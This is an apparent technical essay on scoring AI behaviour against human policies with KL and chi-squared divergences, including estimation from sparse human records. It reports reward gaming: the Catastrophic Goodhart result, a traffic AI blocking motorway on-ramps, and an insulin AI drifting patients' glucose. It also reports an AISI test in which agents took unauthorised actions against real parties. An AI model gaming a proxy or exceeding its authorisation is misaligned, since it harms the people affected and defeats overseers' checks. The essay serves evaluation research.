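Closeness can also fail to stop an AI from gaming its reward. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They subtract a penalty from this reward based on the trained model's reverse KL from the original language model, which takes the place of the human policy here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the penalty prevents errors in the reward model from doing damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

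The measured reward can be split into the true value of an answer and an error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential function as the level rises.

Suppose the original model's measured reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, they choose a very high reward level t, raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c, and leave everything else in its original proportions. Each of these outcomes is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The reverse KL is at most about

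(c/t) × [−ln(original probability of exceeding t)].

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises. If the original probability were e^(−t), the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, the logarithm would equal t, and the cost would stay near c.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the average reward can grow while the divergence shrinks. In the invented example below, the original model's reward exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises that probability to 1/t^0.8.

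| Level t | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average measured reward | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion billion | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |

The policy in the bottom row has the highest measured reward and is also the closest to the original model in both directions of KL divergence. If the true value of answers is not heavy-tailed, its average must return to the original model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero, so all the extra reward comes from errors. "Catastrophic" here means that the training brings no real benefit. The AI could do worse than the original model if the answers with extreme errors were also harmful, but the theorem does not show that it does.

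The opposite holds when errors are independent of an answer's true value and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare enough. If true value also has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

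Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences with high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem describes a very different case, in which a policy exploits the reward with little KL divergence.

But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails. A light-tailed reward also doesn't guarantee that training helps. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, true performance fell as language models were trained harder on a reward model. They think this happened because the reward model's errors were related to the answers' true value, as would happen if features that raise the measured reward also make answers worse.

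Developers can block the exploit in the theorem by capping the reward, but this may cause other problems. A trading AI with a capped reward would have no reason to stop a loss from growing once it had passed the cap.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward gaming by comparison with a base policy. A measured reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward when the base policy acts. An AI trained on that proxy games it if the AI gets less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy is modelled on human drivers, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster. An AI trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

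They argue for comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. In their example, an AI gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients and has an incentive to save money on it. At each step it gives only slightly less than the base policy does, so the two look similar if only their actions are compared. Over time, the small differences push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations reveals this, because the base policy rarely lets glucose get that far.

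They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(AI‖base) = Σ q²/p − 1,

where q is the AI's probability and p is the base policy's. An action that is rare under the base policy adds about q²/p, compared with about q ln(q/p) in reverse KL. Without the logarithm, the penalty grows much faster as the action becomes rarer for the base policy. Applied to the refund example, with human staff as the base, this changes the order of the AIs.

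| | Reverse KL (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, which gives too many refunds | 0.389 | 0.57 |
| Lapsing AI, which deletes 1% of accounts | 0.037 | 1.00 |
| Reckless AI, which deletes 20% of accounts | 1.342 | 400 |

The Lapsing AI now scores worse than the Narrow AI, as most customers would want. But, like KL, the formula doesn't account for how much harm an action does.

Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL to situations instead of actions does not remove the weakness they found. Chi-squared (χ²) helps when the base policy's measured reward has a finite standard deviation, because the average reward can then rise by at most that standard deviation times √χ². In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 630 in the top row to 250 million in the bottom row, while KL falls.

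Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much true reward an AI can lose. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the AI might be worse than the base policy. The guarantee applies only if the base policy could also reach every situation the AI enters and take every action the AI takes there.

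They tested the idea in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, an AI sets lockdown rules, and its proxy reward ignores their political cost. In the gardening task, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In the language model task, the model trains on a small reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

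| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions only | 16.94 |

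For glucose, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing situations, and for tomatoes most of it came from chi-squared. For the language model, the gain from chi-squared was small compared with the variation between training runs. The model wrote a single reply to each prompt, so comparing situations and comparing actions were equivalent. Chi-squared is not always better, since the best result in the pandemic simulation (−10.24) came from applying KL to situations without the actions.

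These results also use, for each kind of penalty, the weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose the weight that way. Situations are also harder to compare in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train another neural network to estimate the divergence, whereas the divergence between two policies' actions is easy to calculate.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst true reward that could have the stated correlation with the proxy. They train the AI to do as well as possible against that worst case. Their formula for the guaranteed gain is

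r × (gain in proxy) − √((1 − r²)(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)).

In the example with a χ² of 1.5, this raises the guarantee slightly, from 0.33 to 0.38. In tests in five environments, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its results varied less as the correlation changed. But the worst case has no limit in situations the base policy never reaches, because a correlation measured under that policy gives no information about rewards there.

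### Counting unauthorised acts

Evaluators can also count the acts that worry them, without comparing the AI with humans. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs.

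| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised act | Unauthorised acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers bear more directly on misalignment than a KL score does, because the evaluators decided which acts were unacceptable, without needing human probabilities. A model would not score worse for being more honest or skilful than humans, and a vice common among humans would still count against it if it was on the evaluators' list.

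The count is also closely related to forward KL from a trusted human tester. Suppose the tester would never take an unauthorised action, and the analyst records only whether each run contained one. Forward KL is then −ln(1 − q), where q is the proportion of runs with an unauthorised action. This gives 0.235 nats for Mythos 5 and 0.029 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same ranking as the count. Reverse KL is infinite for both models, so it cannot rank them.

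Counts depend on how evaluators divide up behaviour. AISI says most of the 19 acts came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Counting runs gives a clearer comparison between models, but treats a run with one minor act the same as a run with several serious ones.

A count of zero can also be misleading in a small sample. Even if each of the five other models had a 6.6% chance of an unauthorised act in every run, there would be a 5% probability of seeing none in 44 runs.

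A count also doesn't explain why an act happened. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely the same behaviour is in other conditions.

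Human testers given the same task and faulty prompt might also have broken the rules sometimes. The count of unauthorised acts doesn't show how often, but a comparison with human behaviour would. Evaluators can also count an act only if they recognise it as unauthorised, whereas a KL score can rise because of an act that nobody thought to list.

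## What does sparse human data do to the forward score?

The scores so far used exact human probabilities, which no evaluator has. An evaluator usually has a set of records, each showing a situation and what one person did in it. Forward KL is easier to estimate from these records than reverse KL, because it averages over human actions and each recorded action is a sample from the human policy.

### Scoring an AI on recorded actions

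For each record, the evaluator puts the AI in the same situation and notes the probability it gives to the action the person took. The average surprisal of the recorded actions under these probabilities estimates the cross-entropy without requiring a human model. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many sets of records, because each action's average frequency in the records equals its probability under the human policy.

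Researchers who study how people play strategic games already score their models this way. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) uses the likelihood of the recorded actions, which is the probability a model gives to the whole set of records. Counting correct predictions would consider only the action to which each model gives the highest probability. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) say in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* that total surprisal is perhaps the most common score in the field. They assume that each record comes from a different person. A hundred records of two employees would provide little information about the rest of the staff.

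Suppose 100 records in the refund example show 64 refunds, 28 requests for a receipt, 8 escalations and no deletions. The Narrow AI, which refunds nearly everyone, has a surprisal of 0.03 nats for each refund, 3.91 for each receipt request and 4.62 for each escalation, so its average is 1.484 nats. The Reckless AI, which deletes one account in five, averages 1.071. Their true cross-entropies are 1.654 and 1.121. An average over 100 records typically differs from the true value by about 0.20 nats for the Narrow AI and 0.06 for the Reckless AI.

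### The missing human entropy

Forward KL is the cross-entropy minus the human entropy, and the procedure gives only the cross-entropy. That is enough to rank two AIs on the same records, because the unknown entropy is the same for both and cancels. As d'Eon and colleagues point out, adding a term that depends only on the data leaves the difference between any two models unchanged. The two averages differ by 0.413 nats, which is an estimate of the true difference in forward KL, 0.533 nats. Using the same records for both AIs also reduces the typical error of the difference to 0.15 nats, compared with 0.21 if each AI had its own 100 records.

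The cancellation fails when the records differ. In an example from d'Eon and colleagues, a model predicts that 60% of players will defect in a game. Exactly 60% defect in the first experiment, and 90% defect in the second. The model predicts the second experiment badly, but its average surprisal falls from 0.67 nats to 0.55 because the second group is more predictable.

For the same reason, a single average can't show whether an AI is close to human behaviour. An average of 1.071 nats would be excellent if human staff varied a lot and poor if they nearly always did the same thing. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) separates a model's shortcomings from the part of human behaviour that no model could predict from the same information. It estimates the lowest achievable error by looking up what people did in each situation. By this measure,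 a standard theory of how people value gambles achieved 95% of the possible improvement over a naive guess, while the best model tested of how people make up random sequences achieved 24%. The paper uses error measures other than KL, but human entropy plays the same part here as the lowest achievable error does there.

The method needs many records of each situation, but an evaluator often has only one, because no two customers write quite the same message. Staff who decide every request by coin toss have an entropy of 0.693 nats, while staff whose choice depends entirely on small details of the message have an entropy of zero. If no message recurs, both groups can leave records that look the same.

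Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a related limit for choices between two actions. Suppose people take an action half the time in every situation, and no situation repeats. Any method that guarantees valid 90% confidence intervals for the action's probability, without assumptions about behaviour, must produce intervals with an average length of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many records it uses.

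The evaluator therefore has to pool situations, which introduces another error, or assume that people behave similarly in similar ones. Suppose staff always refund when a message mentions a fault and always ask for a receipt when it doesn't, and half the messages mention one. The entropy in each situation is zero, but the pooled records are split evenly between the two actions, so their entropy is 0.693 nats. An AI that matches the staff exactly has a cross-entropy of zero, so subtracting the pooled entropy gives a forward KL of −0.693, even though KL divergence can't be negative. Pooling the AI's actions as well would bring its score back to zero, but an AI that did the opposite of the staff would then also score zero.

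### Rare actions

An action that people take 1% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, probability of being missing from 100 records. The AI that skips the staff's random 1% fraud check has an infinite forward KL. But if the records contain no fraud check, the AI scores 0.01 nats better than an exact copy of the staff, because it puts the missing 1% on actions that do appear. The evaluator needs 299 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fraud check, and about 30,000 to have the same chance of seeing an account deletion, which staff perform once in 10,000 requests.

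When a rare action does appear, it counts for too much, and a single human deletion can reverse the ranking. The AI that copies the staff but deletes an account only once in a trillion requests has a forward KL of just 0.0017 nats. In 99% of sets of 100 records, nobody deletes an account, and this AI scores almost the same as an exact copy. Most of the other sets contain one deletion, with a surprisal of 27.6 nats, which adds 0.276 to the AI's average. On those records the Reckless AI is likely to score better, because deleting one account in five adds only about 0.24 to its average.

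The estimate can be unbiased despite both errors. Over many sets of records, the slips that count too much offset the ones that never appear, but an evaluator has only one set.

When models assign zero probability to an action, a single record of that action can hide every other difference between them. d'Eon and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1 of 100 participants takes the first of three actions, 19 take the second and 80 take the third. One model predicts 0%, 20% and 80%, and another predicts that everyone will take the second action. Both models have an infinite forward KL because of the one participant who took the first action.

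A common remedy is to assume that people sometimes act at random. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) describes a typical experiment of about 500 trials in which a participant's attention lapses 1% of the time. A few glaring errors are almost inevitable, and a model with a lapse rate gives them a small but reasonable probability. An evaluator could likewise make the AI's policy choose at random 1% of the time before scoring it. With four possible actions, no surprisal could then exceed 6.0 nats, and the recorded deletion would add 0.06 to the average instead of 0.276. But the score would describe a different AI, one that deletes accounts 25 times as often as the staff do. d'Eon and colleagues object to such adjustments because they add a parameter and change the model being evaluated.

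They recommend squared error instead, the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded proportions. Their two models score 0.0002 and 1.296 on it. Squared error stays finite because it gives rare actions very little weight, which is a drawback if the rare action is dangerous. The Lapsing AI, which deletes 1% of accounts, would have a squared error of only 0.00015 against the true human policy.

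### How much do the records miss?

The missing mass is the total probability of the actions that people could have taken but that are not in the records. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate of it while working on the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Their estimate is the number of actions that appear exactly once, divided by the number of records.

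This works because, if we set aside one record, its action is missing from the rest only if that action occurs once in the whole set. The proportion of such records is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next record will show a new action.

Suppose an evaluator uses a finer list of actions and collects 200 records of comparable refund requests.

| Action | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Refund | 118 |
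| Ask for a receipt | 49 |
| Escalate | 19 |
| Offer a voucher | 6 |
| Offer a replacement | 2 |
| Phone the customer | 2 |
| Four other actions | 1 each |

Four actions appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 4/200, or 2%. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give a formula for its average squared error. Leaving out terms that vanish fastest as the records grow, it is

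(1/n) × [2Φ₂/n + (Φ₁/n)(1 − Φ₁/n)],

where n is the number of records and Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the expected numbers of actions seen once and twice. Using the observed counts of 4 and 2 gives 0.0002, so the typical error is about 1.4 percentage points. Whatever the human policy is, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average squared error is at most about 0.618/n, which for 200 records means a typical error of at most 5.6 points.

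An evaluator can use this estimate to show that an AI's score is too good. Suppose the AI's probabilities for the ten recorded actions sum to 0.9999, leaving 0.0001 for everything else. If people do something else 2% of the time, the forward KL must be at least 0.086 nats, even if the AI perfectly matches the relative frequencies of the recorded actions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, with all the unrecorded actions grouped into one.

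The estimate covers only the total, so the evaluator cannot use it to learn whether the missing 2% consists of thank-you cards or deleted accounts. It can also be far too low in relative terms. In the earlier set of 64 refunds, 28 receipts and 8 escalations, no action appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although staff do sometimes delete accounts. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass can be reliable in relative terms for every possible distribution. With one record per situation, every action appears once, so the estimate is always 100% unless the evaluator pools situations.

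### Entropy estimates that are too low

An evaluator who has several records of the same situation and wants the forward KL itself needs to estimate the entropy of the human behaviour. The obvious method, known as the plug-in estimate, is to calculate the entropy of the recorded proportions. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) explains why this estimate is too low on average. The recorded proportions are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so random errors in the proportions lower the estimate more than they raise it.

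Subtracting an entropy estimate that is too low makes the forward KL estimate too high. For example, an AI that copies the human policy exactly should score zero. The estimate of its average surprisal is unbiased, so its estimated forward KL equals, on average, the average shortfall in the entropy estimate. The table gives the figures for the refund example, where the true human entropy is 0.899 nats.

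| Records of each situation | Average plug-in entropy (nats) | Average forward KL of an exact copy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.888 | 0.011 |

With five records of each situation, a perfect copy of the staff appears as far from them as the Reckless AI really is. Adding more situations does not help. With ten thousand situations and five records of each, the average would still be very close to 0.228, and the random error would be too small to make the evaluator suspect a problem.

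The oldest correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the plug-in entropy, where K is the number of possible actions and N is the number of records. For 100 records of the refund example, it adds 3/200, or 0.015 nats, which is close to the 0.011 needed. For five records it adds 0.3 nats, which is too much and makes the exact copy's forward KL −0.072. Some analysts instead set K to the number of different actions that appear in the records. With five records, that version adds 0.12 nats on average and leaves the exact copy's forward KL at 0.105.

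*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that the correction assumes a known, finite number of possible actions, which free-form replies do not have. The correction can also fail badly when few outcomes repeat. In tests on neural networks, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to an information estimate that was too high, and the corrected value fell as low as −3.17 bits (about −2.2 nats). The negative value made the failure obvious. Other corrections also failed under the same conditions, but this was harder to detect because they barely changed the estimate.

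One of the other corrections, by Chao and Shen, builds on the Good–Turing estimate. It first scales down every recorded proportion to leave room for the missing mass. It then divides each action's contribution by the probability that an action that rare would appear in the records, which gives rare actions more weight. For the 200 records above, the plug-in entropy is 1.183 nats. The Miller–Madow correction, using the ten recorded actions, raises it to 1.205, and the Chao–Shen correction raises it to 1.256. The records alone are not enough to determine which estimate is closest to the true entropy, so a difference of less than about 0.07 nats in forward KL may come only from the choice of correction.

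The choice of estimator has affected published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives people use for them. The measure of association, like forward KL, is calculated by subtracting an estimated entropy from another quantity. With a better estimator, the association fell by nearly half in several languages, for example from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian. It remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

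### AI systems that hide their probabilities

Some AI systems return only an action and not its probability. Even when the probability of every token is available, a language model that writes out its reasoning first can reach the same action through too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities. In both cases, the evaluator has to estimate the action's probability by running the AI many times in each recorded situation and counting how often it does what the person did.

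Estimating surprisal from a fixed number of AI runs gives a biased result. If the AI never matches the person, the estimated probability is zero and the surprisal is infinite. Adding one to both the number of matches and the number of runs keeps the surprisal finite, but underestimates large surprisals. The Narrow AI asks for a receipt with probability 0.02, a surprisal of 3.91 nats. With 20 runs, this method gives 2.79 nats on average, so the score under-penalises the AI's most serious omission. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the problem to losing 100 bets on a slot machine. The player can tell that the chance of winning is probably low, but not whether it is 1% or 0.01%, which is a large difference on a logarithmic scale.

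They recommend running the model until it matches the person. If the first match comes on run K, the estimated surprisal is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or zero if the first run matches. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is never more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however rare the action is. Over 100 records, the sampling therefore adds a typical error of at most 0.13 nats to the average. Bias would not shrink in this way as the records accumulated, and van Opheusden and colleagues warn that it can reverse a comparison between two models.

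An action that the AI takes with probability q needs 1/q runs on average, so less likely actions need more runs. For the Narrow AI, a refund needs about one run, a receipt 50 and a deletion 10,000. Scoring it on 100 human records would take about 2,700 runs on average, compared with about 375 for the Reckless AI. If the AI never takes the recorded action, the runs never end, so the evaluator has to set a limit. Stopping after 10,000 failures and counting the surprisal as 9.8 nats makes the score too low, but by then the evaluator knows that the AI almost never does what the person did.

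The AI therefore does most of the extra work, and running it again usually costs less than hiring a person. It can also face the same situation thousands of times from a fresh start, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts.

More runs cannot solve the problem completely. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that every method's worst-case error is unbounded when both policies are available only through samples. Suppose people take an action half the time, and the AI takes it either once in a million runs or once in a trillion. In a thousand runs, the action will almost certainly not appear in either case, but the two forward KLs differ by 6.9 nats. An accurate estimate is possible if the evaluator can assume a ceiling on the ratio of human to AI probability. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) show in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between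 Discrete Distributions* that the number of AI samples needed then grows in proportion to that ceiling, while the number of human records needed hardly depends on it.

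## What does sparse human data do to the reverse score?

Reverse KL averages over what the AI does, so the evaluator needs the human probability of every action the AI takes. Human records are a poor source for these probabilities because the AI may take actions that nobody in the records took. Forward KL avoids this problem because it requires only the AI's probabilities for recorded human actions.

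An evaluator can find the AI's entropy without human data. The other part of reverse KL is the average surprisal of the AI's actions to someone who expects human behaviour. Calculating it requires a human model, which is an estimate of the human policy fitted to recorded human actions.

The simplest human model uses the recorded proportions. The earlier set of 100 refund requests contained 64 refunds, 28 requests for a receipt, 8 escalations and no deletions, so this model gives deletion a probability of zero. Reverse KL is therefore infinite for the Narrow AI, the Reckless AI and the Lapsing AI, which all delete accounts occasionally. It is also infinite for an exact copy of the staff, who delete an account in one of every 10,000 requests. In 99% of sets of 100 records, nobody deletes an account, so the exact copy would nearly always get the worst possible score.

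Leaving out the unrecorded actions would keep the score finite, but the AI would then receive no penalty for its deletions. On these records, the Reckless AI would score −0.175 nats, which is better than the exact copy's 0.004.

Whole situations can also be missing from the records. In the two-step version of the example, the Reckless AI reaches the step after a deletion in about 20% of episodes, while humans reach it in 0.01%. An evaluator would need about a million human episodes to collect 100 records of that step. It would be quicker to tell staff they have just deleted an account and ask what they would do next, but their answers might differ from what they would do after a real mistake.

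### Smoothing sets the score

Smoothing removes the infinities by giving some probability to actions that the records do not contain. The simplest version adds a constant c to every count. If an action appears n times in N records, and there are K possible actions, its estimated human probability is

(n + c) / (N + Kc).

Suppose there are 100 records and 10 possible actions, and the AI takes one unrecorded action 5% of the time. The table shows how much that action contributes to reverse KL for three values of c.

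| Added to each count | Estimated human probability | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.311 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001% | 0.771 |

The AI and the records are the same in every row, but the contribution in the bottom row is nine times that in the top row. Each further tenfold cut in c would add 0.05 × ln 10, or 0.115 nats, so the contribution has no upper limit.

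The records only partly narrow down these values. An action that people take 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of being missing from 100 records, so the true human probability is unlikely to be much higher than 3%. The contribution is therefore unlikely to be much below 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.03), or 0.026 nats. It has no upper limit, because people may never take the action. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the unrecorded actions, but not how to divide it among them.

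The choice of c can also change which of two AIs scores better. The next table uses the 100 refund records to compare the Narrow AI with an AI that deletes 10% of accounts and otherwise acts as humans do.

| Human probabilities used | Narrow AI, reverse KL | AI that deletes 10%, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.389 | 0.596 |
| Records, adding 1 | 0.352 | 0.150 |
| Records, adding 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.600 |
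| Records, adding 0.000001 | 0.331 | 1.521 |

The Narrow AI's score hardly depends on c, because nearly everything it does appears in the records. The other AI's score varies tenfold, and adding 1 makes that AI look closer to human behaviour than the Narrow AI does. Adding 0.01 gives almost the right answer, but only because it happens to put human deletions at one in 10,000, a rate an evaluator could not have known from 100 records.

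When the records contain no example of a situation, the formula gives every action a probability of c/(Kc), or 1/K, whatever the value of c. With ten possible actions, an AI that chose uniformly at random would score zero. An AI that always took the same action would score ln 10, or 2.303 nats, whether that action was harmless or disastrous.

### How many human records are enough?

Bu and colleagues prove that no method can estimate a KL divergence reliably for every pair of policies, and Han and colleagues prove the same. This limit applies to both directions, and in reverse KL the difficulty comes from the human policy.

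The proof by Bu and colleagues uses two policies that are hard to tell apart from samples. To apply the example to reverse KL, suppose an AI takes a certain action half the time. People take it with probability 1/(2s) in one case and e^(−s) in the other, where s is a large number. If s is 1,000, the first probability is one in 2,000 and the second is a decimal with 434 zeros after the point. The action would be missing from about 95% of sets of 100 human records in the first case and from almost all of them in the second. But the reverse KL is 3.1 nats in the first case and 499 in the second. A larger s makes the two human policies harder to distinguish and widens the gap between the scores.

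The AI's policy is the same in both cases, so knowing it exactly would not help. Forward KL is easier to estimate from sparse human data, because the small probabilities that can make it very large are the AI's.

Reverse KL can be estimated accurately if we assume that no action is more than f times as likely for the AI as for humans. With k possible actions, the best methods then need more than about k/ln k samples of AI behaviour and k × f/ln k samples of human behaviour. Bu and colleagues and Han and colleagues reached this result independently.

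Han and colleagues also give requirements for the chi-squared divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. The chi-squared divergence penalises rare actions more heavily than KL does. The squared Hellinger distance is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over all actions and is the same in both directions. The table applies Han and colleagues' formulas to 1,000 possible actions and a ceiling of 100.

| Measure | Human records | AI runs |
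|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 145 | 14,500 |
| Reverse KL | 14,500 | 145 |
| χ²(AI‖human) | 1.4 million | 10,000 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 145 | 145 |

These figures omit constant factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. They also describe the worst case for a single situation, and comparing an easier pair of policies may take fewer records. An evaluator who can read the AI's probabilities doesn't need the AI runs but still needs the human records.

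Reverse KL needs about a hundred times as many human records as forward KL, because the ceiling multiplies the human side. Chi-squared needs about a hundred times as many as reverse KL. Its heavier penalty for rare actions also magnifies any error in a small human probability.

The Hellinger distance needs no ceiling, because it stays between zero and one. But it gives little weight to how rare an action is among humans. If an AI does something 5% of the time, that action adds at most 0.025 to the squared distance, even if no human would ever do it.

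Simple smoothing needs more data than the best methods. Bu and colleagues study adding a constant, and Han and colleagues study treating an action missing from the records as if it had appeared once. Either approach needs more than about k × f human records for reverse KL, or 100,000 in the example. The best methods need fewer records because they treat rare and common actions differently. For rare actions, they replace the logarithm with a polynomial, which they can estimate without bias. For common actions, they use the recorded proportions with a correction.

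The ceiling is hard to justify in a safety test. The Reckless AI deletes accounts 2,001 times as often as humans do, so an evaluator who assumes a ceiling of 100 rules out such an AI before looking at the data.

### Human models that are too certain

Evaluators can make better use of scarce records by fitting a human model that treats similar situations alike. A neural network trained on the records, for example, can give a probability for any action in any situation. Writing h(a) for the model's estimate of the human probability p(a), and q(a) for the AI's probability,

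measured reverse KL = true reverse KL + Σ q(a) ln [p(a) / h(a)].

The last term is the error, averaged over the AI's actions. The score is too high if the model underestimates how often humans do what the AI does, and too low if it overestimates this.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues found a case where the score is too high in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). They trained AI agents to control simulated robots, using a reward and a penalty for reverse KL from a model of expert behaviour. Each action was a list of numbers, and the model predicted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over actions. The mean was the most likely action, and the variance was how much the model expected the expert's actions to spread around it.

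With distributions of this kind, a gap between the AI's mean action and the predicted one adds

(difference in means)² / (2 × predicted variance)

to reverse KL. A difference of 0.2 adds 2 nats if the predicted variance is 0.01, and 20 nats if it is 0.001. Smoothing errors are milder, since a human probability that is ten times too small adds only 2.3 nats each time the AI takes the action. In the Gaussian formula, a variance that is ten times too small makes the whole penalty ten times larger.

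The usual training method chooses the means and variances that make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, so it doesn't reward accurate variances in situations without demonstrations. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues found that the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and almost zero elsewhere, where it kept shrinking as training continued. The predictions were therefore most confident where the model had no data, which is where the variance should have been largest.

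To isolate the effect of the variance, the researchers took a model whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible reward and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the size of the training updates grew sharply, and the agents learned more slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

Setting a minimum variance kept the penalty finite, but the agent still had to stay close to poor predictions in unfamiliar situations. Averaging several neural networks (an ensemble) did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

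#### Gaussian processes

Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action by comparing the new situation with the recorded ones. Its predicted variance grows as the new situation becomes less like the recorded ones.

One experiment tested whether the variance alone made the difference. Several agents trained against models that had the same mean actions but different variances. Those mean actions opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, the agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, while with variances from the Gaussian process they succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

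The method also worked with very little data. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps was as useful as 15 demonstrations totalling 15,000 steps. The method needed more computing time, but the increase was manageable. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

These results are about how well agents learn, and some of the demonstrators were trained AI agents, not people. For an evaluator, they are good evidence that a neural network can make reverse KL far too high in unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that a Gaussian process makes it accurate. All the tests used numerical actions, and a model for words or computer commands would need a different form.

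A large predicted variance is also less helpful for detecting danger than for learning. If the predicted variance is 1, the same difference of 0.2 adds only 0.02 nats. This helps an agent in training explore where the expert left no example, but it gives a safety evaluator a score that hardly changes with the AI's behaviour when nobody knows what a human would do.

### Human models that rule out too little

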